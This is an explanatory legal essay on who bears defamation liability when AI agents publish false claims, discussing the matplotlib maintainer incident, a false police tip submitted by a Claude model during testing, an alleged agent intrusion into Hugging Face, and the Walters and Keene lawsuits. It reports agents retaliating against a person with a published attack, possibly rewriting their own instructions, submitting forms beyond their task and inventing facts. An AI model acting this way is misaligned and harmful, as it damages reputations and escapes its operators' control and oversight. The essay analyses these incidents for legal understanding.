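# Who is liable when an AI agent publishes defamatory claims

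## The parties involved and the law that applies to them

Defamation law lets a person recover damages for a false statement of fact that injures their reputation. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that takes actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human approval. It can search the web for information about a named person, write an article from the results and post it on a public site before any human has read it. If the article falsely accuses that person of something disgraceful, the injury is familiar to defamation law, but liability is hard to assign because several people and companies contributed to the text, and possibly none of them wrote it or knew that it existed.

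According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has yet ruled on an agent's act as such, and no legal regime divides responsibility among the companies behind an agent. The American suits that the law firm Haynes Boone reviewed in 2025 arose from the output of chatbots and AI search tools. In one of them, Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Most conclusions about agents are therefore inferences from these cases and from much older rules about newspapers, bookshops and employers.

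### From answering a question to posting in public

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes language models as "copilots" that produce content when a user asks for it, and agents as "autopilots". An autopilot is given an open-ended goal, makes a plan and carries it out using external tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, with limited human oversight.

For defamation, the main difference between a chatbot and an agent is who reads the text first. A chatbot's answer goes to the person who asked, who can doubt it, check it and decide whether to repeat it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) makes the general point that the passivity of such systems limits their harms, since a human has to interpret the output and act on it. An agent with its own social media account can post without a human in between, so the first reader may be the victim's employer.

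Agents also change the scale of publication. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a business owner who tells an agent to write posts about a new product and spread them over seven social networks for two weeks. They then imagine a hostile user who orders 100,000 posts falsely calling Donald Trump a paid puppet of Russia, and has the agent make them look like the work of many different people. That user chose the lie, but the harder cases are those in which perhaps nobody did. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the research institute HIIG, describes how an agent published a personal attack in February 2026 on a software developer who had rejected its code. Such cases are a problem for the law of civil wrongs because, as Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI*, the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the AI's developer may not have specifically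 foreseen it.

This is a matter of degree. If a person reads and approves every draft before it goes out, the agent is close to a chatbot whose output that person posts. A commentator similarly told The Daily Record (2025) that someone who lightly edits and publishes AI output is clearly a publisher, but that the position is less clear when the whole process is automatic.

### Who controls what

The first company in the chain behind an agent's post is the model developer, which trains the language model. Riedl and Desai describe how, after the initial training, developers train the model on example prompts with preferred responses, then use a second program to score its outputs and adjust the model to make low-scoring responses less likely. Much of a model's tendency to refuse a request for a smear comes from this stage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that restrictions on prohibited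 content work more reliably when the developer builds them in at this stage than when every later company in the chain has to build its own. But a developer normally doesn't know whom a particular agent will write about, and a malicious user with the right hardware and skills can obtain a model that never went through the later training.

Sometimes a company other than the trainer runs the model on its servers. *AI Agents are not ready* lists this "model host" separately because it sets the policies under which others may use the model.

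The next party is the framework supplier, which provides the software that connects a model to memory, tools and accounts so that it can act. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this software as a "wrapper". The wrapper sends the model a description of the user's request and the current situation, and the model returns text recommending what to do. The wrapper then activates the tools that carry out the recommendation, checks the new situation and repeats the process. A model on its own only produces text, so an accusation it writes becomes a public post when the wrapper activates the posting tool. The supplier writes the default instructions and decides whether the software, as delivered, pauses for human approval before it posts.

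A popular example is OpenClaw, a project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It gained a large following in late January 2026, when it was still called Clawdbot. As Li explains in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, it runs on the user's own machine, connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and can read email and run commands on the computer. Anyone can copy its code. A supplier of that kind probably has little ability to see or stop what any one copy posts.

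The operator is the person or company that sets the agent running. Operators choose the agent's goal, give it accounts and passwords, decide what it may do without asking, and can switch it off. They know the agent's purpose best, but they may know less than any other party about how it fails. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users can be unaware of limitations that others identified earlier in the supply chain.

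The hosting platform stores and displays the post. It had no part in writing the post, but it can remove the text or suspend the account. The victim has no control over how the post is written or hosted. Victims can reply in public, sue, or give notice, which means telling one of the other parties that a specific statement is false or unlawful.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplied everything from the model to the browsing software for its first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, and the customer supplied little beyond the task. With OpenClaw, the model, the framework and the accounts may come from three parties who have never dealt with one another. *Regulating AI Agents* warns about such arrangements, noting that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, who lack the practical control to do it.

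### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States, defamation is mainly state law, within federal constitutional limits, so the details vary from state to state (Digital Media Law Project, *Defamation*). The core is stable, and Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), an article by two practising lawyers, lists four elements: the statement was factual, false and defamatory; the defendant published it to someone other than the plaintiff; the defendant was at fault; and harm resulted.

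Under the standard definition reproduced in Open Casebook's *Defamation*, a statement is defamatory if it tends to lower a person "in the estimation of the community" or to deter others from dealing with them. Readers must be able to tell that it is about the plaintiff. It must also be provably false, which excludes pure opinion. Calling a programmer's work ugly is opinion, but writing that the programmer took bribes is a factual claim that evidence can confirm or refute. Written defamation is libel and spoken defamation is slander, so an agent's defamatory post would be libel.

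In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than its subject. A blog post meets this definition once a single stranger reads it. If an agent emails an insulting statement only to its target, it has not published the statement.

Fault is the hardest element of defamation to apply to AI agents, because it concerns a state of mind or a standard of conduct. The degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that public officials can recover damages for a falsehood about their official conduct only if they prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, rather than that the defendant bore ill will. The Court reasoned that if people had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim, they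 would hold back even true criticism for fear of being unable to prove it.

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), public figures face the same test as officials. Most public figures are people who have thrust themselves into a particular public controversy, but a few have so much power or influence that they count as public figures for all purposes. States may set a lower standard for private individuals but may not impose liability without fault. The Court thought private individuals deserved more protection because they have not invited scrutiny and have fewer ways to answer a lie in public.

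The lower standard is commonly negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Arizona, for instance, ordinarily requires private plaintiffs to prove only negligence, according to a practice guide on the legal database vLex. The choice of standard could decide a case about an agent. A private person would need to show that someone involved was careless, perhaps in how the operator configured the software. A senator would need to show that someone knew the post was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and there may be no one who had even seen the post.

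The last element of a defamation claim is harm. In *Gertz* the Court counted humiliation, mental anguish and damage to reputation as actual injury, so a plaintiff need not show lost income. At least where the statement concerns a public matter, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. To recover presumed damages, which require no proof of loss, or punitive damages, the plaintiff must prove actual malice.

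### Answering for words that someone else produced

Nobody can sue an AI agent. Software is not a legal person, it has no money to pay damages, and the financial and criminal penalties that restrain a human representative do not restrain it, as Riedl and Desai observe. A person or a company must therefore be liable for what an agent posts. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) reach the same position by treating AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable humans. Three older bodies of law deal with people's liability for words they did not write.

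Common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, distinguishes publishers from distributors. A newspaper is a publisher and is liable for a libel it repeats as though it had made the statement first. Bookshops and libraries are distributors, liable only if they knew or had reason to know that what they passed on was defamatory. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, describes the publisher's liability as strict, meaning that ignorance is no excuse. That was the traditional rule, but since *Gertz* an American publisher must at least have been careless to be liable. In practice, a publisher now has to take care before it prints, whereas a distributor can usually wait until something alerts it to the defamatory material.

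Online platforms never fitted this scheme well. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes two early decisions that classified them differently. In 1991 a federal court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor because it exercised no editorial control over a forum it carried. In 1995 a New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, exposing it to heavier liability, because it screened its message boards with software and moderators.

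Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, the main American example of intermediary immunity, which protects a party from liability for carrying other people's words. Courts often dismiss claims on this ground early, without examining whether the platform was careless. Since the 1997 appeal decision in *Zeran v. America Online*, they have applied the protection even when the victim had notified the platform. But the immunity covers only content "provided by another person", as the Congressional Research Service puts it. This limit is important for agents because it leaves open who that other person is when software wrote the words.

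Vicarious liability extends responsibility to someone who may have done nothing wrong. Most commonly, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment, as Geistfeld (2024) explains in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American rules, defines an employee for this purpose as an agent whose principal (the person the agent acts for) controls, or has the right to control, how the agent does the work. The employer is not vicariously liable if the employee was pursuing an independent course of conduct not meant to serve any purpose of the employer.

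The word "agent" is misleading here because in law an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and a program cannot agree to anything. Powell notes that both parties to an agency relationship must be persons, and that the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. On that view, a post by an AI agent is closer to something the operator did with a tool than to a wrong by the operator's employee. Desai and Riedl likewise doubt that lawyers should apply the rules for human agents directly to what is "fundamentally software", though they think those rules are useful as a list of harms to avoid.

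A victim who looks along the chain for a defendant therefore has four candidates, and the legal question differs for each.

| Possible defendant | What it controls | The legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The goal, accounts and permissions, and the power to stop the agent | Does an operator answer for a post that it neither wrote nor read, through its own carelessness or because the law treats the agent's act as the operator's? |
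| Model developer | Training, and often the terms on which others use the model | Is the company that trained a model responsible for a false statement that the model generated in someone else's project? |
| Framework supplier | Default instructions, connections to tools, and approval steps | Can a supplier be at fault for the design of software that another person installed, configured and ran? |
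| Hosting platform | Display and removal of the post, and suspension of the account | Does the immunity for other people's content extend to text that an agent wrote, even after the victim has given notice? |

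## What happened when agents made accusations on their own

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Most of the public information about the case comes from *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts that Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog as the story unfolded. As the victim, Shambaugh is not a neutral witness, but other people can check much of the evidence because it is public activity on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work.

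### The rejected code and the article

On GitHub, an outsider who wants to change a project's code submits a "pull request", which a maintainer accepts or closes. The account crabby-rathbun, whose agent went by MJ Rathbun, submitted one proposing a small speed improvement to matplotlib. In *12th February 2026*, Willison (2026) noted that the request responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", and that the account's profile displayed the crab and lobster emoji popular among OpenClaw users.

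Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, so that machine-written submissions don't overwhelm its volunteers. This task was also meant for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement and spent more time describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken, so that a newcomer could get some practice. An agent gets nothing lasting from that practice. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having.

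The agent replied to the closure with a link to an article on its own website. The article was about 1,100 words long and, according to Jonas' Corner, a personal blog, was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past code contributions and, according to AI Threat Watch's *Attacked by a Bot*, mixed real information about him from the internet with false claims. The link, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, contains the date 11 February 2026 and a github.io address, so GitHub hosted the accusation as well as the code.

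Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's week from the account's activity record, which a reader of his blog had shown him how to extract. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours in and posted an apology before the 59 hours ended, but the article stayed online. The agent then kept submitting code to other projects and writing about it on its blog. Its operator left it running for six days after the attack.

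Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article. This was not a survey, but it suggests that the article persuaded a fair number of strangers, even though Shambaugh was unusually well prepared to respond. He immediately recognised the author as an AI agent, already knew how OpenClaw worked, and had time to draft a rebuttal the same day.

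### What the operator said, and what the evidence supports

Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to get in touch, and someone eventually did so anonymously. The operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software on its own. Its instructions were to look for projects, propose changes, respond to comments and blog frequently, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

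The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published, and said their only response to the agent's reports of negative feedback was "you should act more professional". One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not", but a plaintiff's lawyer would want to ask about the line.

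The operator had put the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) isolated from the operator's personal data, given it its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers. According to Shambaugh, no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Anyone hoping to sue a model developer would therefore first have to establish whose model wrote the article.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, a plain text file in which OpenClaw stores a description of the agent's personality. The agent reads the file at the start of each session, and both the operator and the agent can edit it. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Its section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, but said "Everything else is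 fair game". The file did not require the agent to verify claims about people or to ask before naming them. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was and found no sign of a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

GitHub's records confirm the pull request, the agent's reply, the timing and the long unbroken run of activity. They don't show what, if anything, the operator typed to the agent during those 59 hours. The agent separately posted a copy of SOUL.md that matches the operator's version except for some missing lines at the end, but this is weak corroboration because the operator could post to the same blog. The only source for the denials, the short replies and the use of several providers is the operator, who is anonymous and has a motive to play down their involvement. The best evidence is probably gone, since Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing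 AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server.

The agent's explanations don't help much. In a later GitHub comment, it wrote that it had received guidance to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but only after the matplotlib incident. That fits the operator's account. But the agent also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh advised readers not to give the comment much weight.

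Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human wrote the article or prompted a chatbot for it. The evidence for autonomy is mostly circumstantial. The agent researched and wrote two posts of about a thousand words each faster than a person could have. The posts read like AI text, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe. The apology and the lack of further attacks also make a deliberate troll less likely.

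There are also reasons to doubt that the agent acted on its own. The operator waited days before coming forward and then gave a half-hearted apology. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story becoming popular on the forum Hacker News, which would have given someone a reason to stage the incident, though Shambaugh suspects that unconnected opportunists created it. 404 Media is sceptical of claims about agent autonomy in general in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where much of the activity was clearly human.

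Shambaugh's 75% is a personal estimate, and it covers two different scenarios. In one, the operator wrote a combative personality file and the attack was predictable. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote its own file until it became combative. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies between the two, and argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to the public, since either scenario makes personal attacks easy to carry out and hard to trace.

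The operator's liability could depend heavily on how the agent came to write the article. An operator who ordered the article would be its author, using the agent as a tool. An operator who wrote belligerent instructions and then stopped paying attention might have been careless, which is a separate route to liability with its own difficulties. If the agent changed those instructions itself, a plaintiff would have to argue that the operator was careless to let an agent with a public blog rewrite its own instructions.

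### Fact, opinion and guesses about motive

Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, as does The Decoder in its headline, *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. That is reasonable in everyday speech, but much of the article doesn't meet the legal definition of defamation.

American courts don't let a writer escape liability by putting "in my opinion" in front of an accusation. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can imply that the speaker knows of actual lies. Courts therefore also consider whether any unstated facts that a statement implies can be proved false. If the writer sets out the true facts behind a harsh conclusion, courts generally treat the conclusion as opinion, because readers can judge whether it follows.

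The table applies this test to the claims that Shambaugh and the press quoted or described. The right-hand column gives the probable outcome if a human had written the same thing, inferred from the general rules.

| What the agent wrote | Type of claim | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed its pull request | Checkable fact | True, so not defamatory |
| The reason was not that the code was bad | Checkable fact | Largely true by Shambaugh's own account |
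| He "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" | Fact with some interpretation | Inexact, because the rule was the project's, but unlikely to injure him |
| He was guilty of gatekeeping, prejudice and discrimination | Opinion | Protected, since readers could see what he had done |
| His own record of contributions made him a hypocrite | Opinion based on facts | Protected if the agent described the record accurately |
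| He was insecure and defending a "fiefdom" | Speculation about motive | Usually opinion, because nobody can prove or disprove it |
| Details that the model invented | False statements of fact | Possibly actionable, if they were also damaging |

The charge of discrimination shows why context matters. If an article said that an employer discriminated against applicants because of their race, a court could test that allegation with evidence. The agent complained, in the opening lines that 404 Media quotes, that a maintainer had turned away AI agents. Readers knew that this was what it meant by "discrimination", and many would approve of it.

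It is a little harder to tell whether a claim about motive is factual. It can be if evidence could prove or disprove it, as bank records could for an accusation of bribery. But no record could show whether Shambaugh felt threatened by a machine, and most readers would take that claim as a disgruntled author's guess.

Shambaugh writes that the agent's posts contained "obvious factual hallucinations", statements the model made up. These are the natural basis for a lawsuit, but he would have to identify each one and show that it harmed his reputation, which a wrong date or an invented performance figure wouldn't do. He would probably sue as a private individual, although a defendant might argue that he had entered a public controversy about AI-written code.

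If a rejected human contributor had posted the same 1,100 words, the result would probably have been a nasty but mostly lawful blog post. This is partly luck, because the setup the operator described had no step at which anyone would have caught a worse claim. If the model had invented a bribe instead of an inferiority complex, the agent could have posted that just as easily.

AI soon produced another false claim about Shambaugh, and this one was unambiguously a claim of fact. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed several quotes to him that he had never written. Shambaugh guesses that the writers had asked a chatbot to fetch quotes from his blog, which blocks AI systems, and that the chatbot made some up when it couldn't read the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes, and its senior AI reporter apologised.

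An invented quotation can be defamatory if it makes the supposed speaker look foolish or wicked. The one that Shambaugh reproduced was not damaging, because it had him warning that AI agents could research people and publish stories about them at scale, which is close to what he thinks. It also came from a named publication with an editor and a reporter who took responsibility, which Shambaugh regards as an example of accountability working. No comparable person publicly took responsibility for the agent's article.

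### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 an agent sent an invented statement to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists several kinds of misbehaviour by its model Claude, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. One of these sites was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases.

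Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the tip form for one of the murders. It wrote that it might have information, that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page at about that time, and that the police should get in touch if this was relevant.

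Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's account, that the tip did not name or describe anyone. It mentioned "someone" matching a description of the perpetrator, but the page contained no such description. The model also left the name and contact fields empty, so the police could not have followed up. Anthropic believes the model was apparently just producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it said further analysis might change this view.

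A defamation claim over the tip would fail because no reader could tell whom it was about. It is also doubtful that the tip was published in the legal sense. The website's records showed it as spam, and according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), nobody had forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. If no human read the tip before then, it is hard to say that the agent communicated it to anyone in July. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the event, and by the police account notified them on 7 October.

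If the model had instead typed in the name of a man living on that street, and a detective had read it, the man would have a recognisable complaint. But he would face a privilege, a rule that shields certain statements from defamation claims because of the setting in which people make them. States want witnesses to talk to the police without worrying about lawsuits, but they disagree about how much protection that requires.

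Many states grant a qualified privilege for reports to the authorities. It protects honest mistakes, but a speaker loses it by abusing it, for example by knowingly lying. Florida's Supreme Court chose this approach in *Fridovich v. Fridovich* (1992). An absolute privilege bars a defamation claim even against a liar, although the state can still prosecute someone for knowingly filing a false report. Pennsylvania's Superior Court adopted an absolute privilege in *Pawlowski v. Smorto* (1991) for statements that private people make to the authorities to bring about criminal charges.

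Neither version fits an agent well. A qualified privilege depends on the speaker's good faith, and here no human had any belief about the tip. An absolute privilege applies regardless of the speaker's state of mind, so it could in theory protect a company whose software had falsely accused a man of murder. A court might well refuse to extend it that far, because the rule exists to encourage witnesses and there was no witness. The model also wasn't trying to get anyone charged. The privilege covers only reports to the authorities, so it would not protect the same accusation if an agent posted it on a public blog.

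The Philadelphia case is simpler than Shambaugh's in one respect, because Anthropic was both the model developer and the operator. It trained the model, wrote its instructions and ran the test. A victim would have had an identifiable, solvent defendant that had published an account of the agent's instructions, including the gap in them. In Shambaugh's case, MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, its model developers were unknown and its server no longer existed. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but asked GitHub not to delete its account because he wanted a public record of what it had done.

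Agents' conduct has already led to litigation on grounds other than defamation. ABC News reports that an AI safety group sued OpenAI after the company's agents allegedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. That dispute is about access to computers. Unlike the plaintiff in that case, someone suing over an agent's words has to identify a false statement, and may first have to persuade a court that readers would take machine-written text as a statement of fact.

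## When machine-written text counts as a published statement of fact

Two American lawsuits deal with this question at length. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court held in May 2025 that a reasonable reader would not have taken a false accusation by ChatGPT as fact. In *Keene v. Google*, a federal judge in Illinois declined in September 2026 to apply the same reasoning to the summaries Google shows above its search results. Neither case involved an agent that posted in public, so any conclusion about agents is an inference from these rulings.

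### The embezzlement claim in Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio shows about gun rights. The only known reader of ChatGPT's accusation against Walters was Frederick Riehl, a friend of his for more than ten years. Riehl edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com and was on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange in detail. It is one party's version, but it cites the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

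On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State and sent Riehl a press release with a link to the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then started a new chat, pasted only its web address and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT answered that it had no access to the internet and could not retrieve documents. That was true of the version he was using, which also had little information about anything after 2021.

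According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT produced the false summary only after further requests. It named Walters as the defendant instead of the attorney general and claimed that the foundation was accusing Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) notes that when Riehl asked for more, ChatGPT elaborated on the invented claims.

Riehl had twice accepted terms of use that mentioned inaccurate output, and there was a warning directly below the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He had received "flat-out fictional" answers before. He also had the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he established that the summary was wrong. He never published the summary. He and Walters later tried to make ChatGPT repeat the mistake, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that it did.

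OpenAI (2023) first tried to end the case by arguing that there had been no publication and "no listener who believed" the output. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, without giving reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which a court grants when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Judge Tracie Cason granted it on 19 May 2025.

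### Which of OpenAI's winning arguments depended on Riehl

Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a plaintiff must show that people could reasonably understand the statement as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. She pointed to the warnings, to ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, and to the fact that the lawsuit was newer than the model's information. She therefore assumed that the reasonable reader knew most of what Riehl knew.

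She also held that the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. This holding may not apply elsewhere. In Delaware, for instance, a plaintiff need not prove that any recipient believed the statement, as Judge Adams noted in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

Walters lost on negligence because he lacked evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He mainly argued that OpenAI had been careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it sometimes made things up. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes Cason's answer that this would be strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect a developer from a claim over any mistaken output.

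Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least for this subject, and so had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce invented answers, and Walters offered no evidence to rebut this.

The last ground was damages. Walters conceded under questioning that the output had not harmed him, which rebutted any presumption of harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

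A court would have to rethink the rulings on meaning and belief for almost any other reader. It would also have to rethink the ruling on harm, since the accusation reached one friend who didn't believe it. But the fault rulings depended mostly on OpenAI's conduct and the gaps in Walters' evidence, although Cason also counted the warnings to users as evidence against actual malice. A developer could rely on much the same reasoning about fault even if thousands of people had read and believed the falsehood.

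Haynes Boone lists several situations the decision doesn't settle, including when many people receive the output and when the victim has told the company about it. Goldman argues that the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance.

### The life sentence in Keene v. Google

James Keene's case involves a more typical audience, people using a search engine. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs. In return for a pardon, he helped the FBI as a prison informant, gathering evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

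Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), which reproduces much of the decision, lists four statements that Google's AI Overviews allegedly made about Keene between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Three answered a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and said, respectively, that he was serving life without parole for multiple convictions, that he was serving life without parole for murdering three women, and that he had a conviction for drug trafficking. The fourth answered "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" and said that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. The software may have confused him with Hall. Each overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false statements. Keene complained three times, and each time Google allegedly apologised and blamed its AI for the errors.

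Google argued that every AI Overview carries a notice that it "may include mistakes", so readers would treat the overview as a starting point for research, not as a statement of fact. It added that anyone could check the claim by following the link.

On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let Keene proceed on the three life-sentence statements. He dismissed the claim over the drug-trafficking statement, which was close to Keene's actual guilty plea.

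Durkin did not decide whether a disclaimer can defeat a claim like this. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the outset, the judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Keene's complaint mentioned no disclaimer, and he said his lawyer's test searches had not shown one, so Durkin did not consider it. Google can raise the argument again if it proves that the people who searched for Keene saw the disclaimer.

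Durkin's answer about the links does not depend on that dispute. None of the cases Google cited established that a link to correct information cures a false statement. He thought the citations made the overviews more convincing, because readers who see a source beside a claim assume the summary reports what the source says. He found *Walters* a poor comparison, since Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and then saw repeated signs that the result was false. Someone who types a name and "net worth" into Google wants a fact and has no particular reason to doubt the answer.

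Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that false overviews continued until late September, including one that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and another a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He names people who saw the same or similar results. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. To that end, he stresses that Google failed to fix the problem for seventeen months after he first reported it. Google had not responded by mid-October.

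In another pending case, described by Quinn Emanuel, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview included the false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. If Wolf River can prove this, it will have more direct evidence that people believe these summaries, and Google will find it hard to argue that reasonable readers would not have taken the statement as fact.

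### How an agent's public post differs

A stranger who comes across an agent's article is much more like Keene's searchers than like Riehl. The stranger didn't ask for the text, may know nothing about the person accused, and probably has no original document to compare it with.

A stranger who reads an agent's post also misses the warnings that a chatbot's user can see. In *Walters*, Riehl was the only reader, and the signs of trouble appeared in his conversation with the chatbot. If he had instead told an agent to read the complaint and blog about it, the failed attempt to open the link would have appeared in the agent's log, which only the operator could check, and the public would have seen a finished article about embezzlement. Terms of use don't help much either, because the operator accepts them when signing up for the model and the blog's readers have never seen them.

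An agent's research can also make a false claim more persuasive. MJ Rathbun's article about Scott Shambaugh drew on his real record of code contributions. Under Durkin's reasoning about citations, links to pages like that beside an invented accusation would probably strengthen the impression of fact. Errors can even arise from accurate material. Bing confused Jeffery Battle with a convicted terrorist, and its summary introduced him as "The Aerospace Professor" before moving to the other man's prison sentence with the word "however". An agent researching someone with a common name could easily make the same mistake, and its readers would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

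Whether a post carries a disclaimer depends on the operator's instructions and the framework's defaults. Without one, the post may look like any other blog article.

### Whether a bot's signature is warning enough

If an agent identifies itself as AI, as some do, its operator could argue that the public knows language models make things up, that courts read statements in context, and that a reasonable person would therefore not treat the agent's accusation as fact. Google makes a similar argument in *Keene*, and *Walters* lends it some support. As a matter of policy, giving legal weight to AI labels might also encourage operators to use them. A commentary from the think tank AEI makes a similar point about *Walters*, arguing that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws.

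Readers can doubt a statement and still understand it as a claim of fact. Walters made this point in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". People may distrust the gossip and still understand that the gossip is accusing someone of theft. Similarly, the label "written by an AI agent" describes how a text was produced, but it doesn't identify the contents as fiction. A label saying that the account publishes made-up stories for entertainment would be a much better defence.

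Cason partly lost sight of this distinction when she treated Riehl's disbelief as proof that the output had no defamatory meaning. But her decision relied on much more than a general warning. Unlike a reader who has only a line in an account's profile to go on, Riehl had relevant experience, a specific message that the model could not open the document, and the real complaint, which contradicted the output.

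Courts may also give general warnings less weight over time. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that people will check AI output less as they come to trust it more, whatever the disclaimer says. Quinn Emanuel doubts that courts will let disclaimers protect companies much while those companies market their tools as accurate research assistants. A Munich court has held that average users read an AI Overview as information from Google itself, according to PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted*.

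The reaction to MJ Rathbun's article gives a little evidence of how readers treat text from AI agents in particular. Readers could hardly have missed that an AI had supposedly written it, yet by Shambaugh's account some commenters took its side. They may have agreed with its opinions without believing every detail, but they do not seem to have dismissed it as meaningless machine output.

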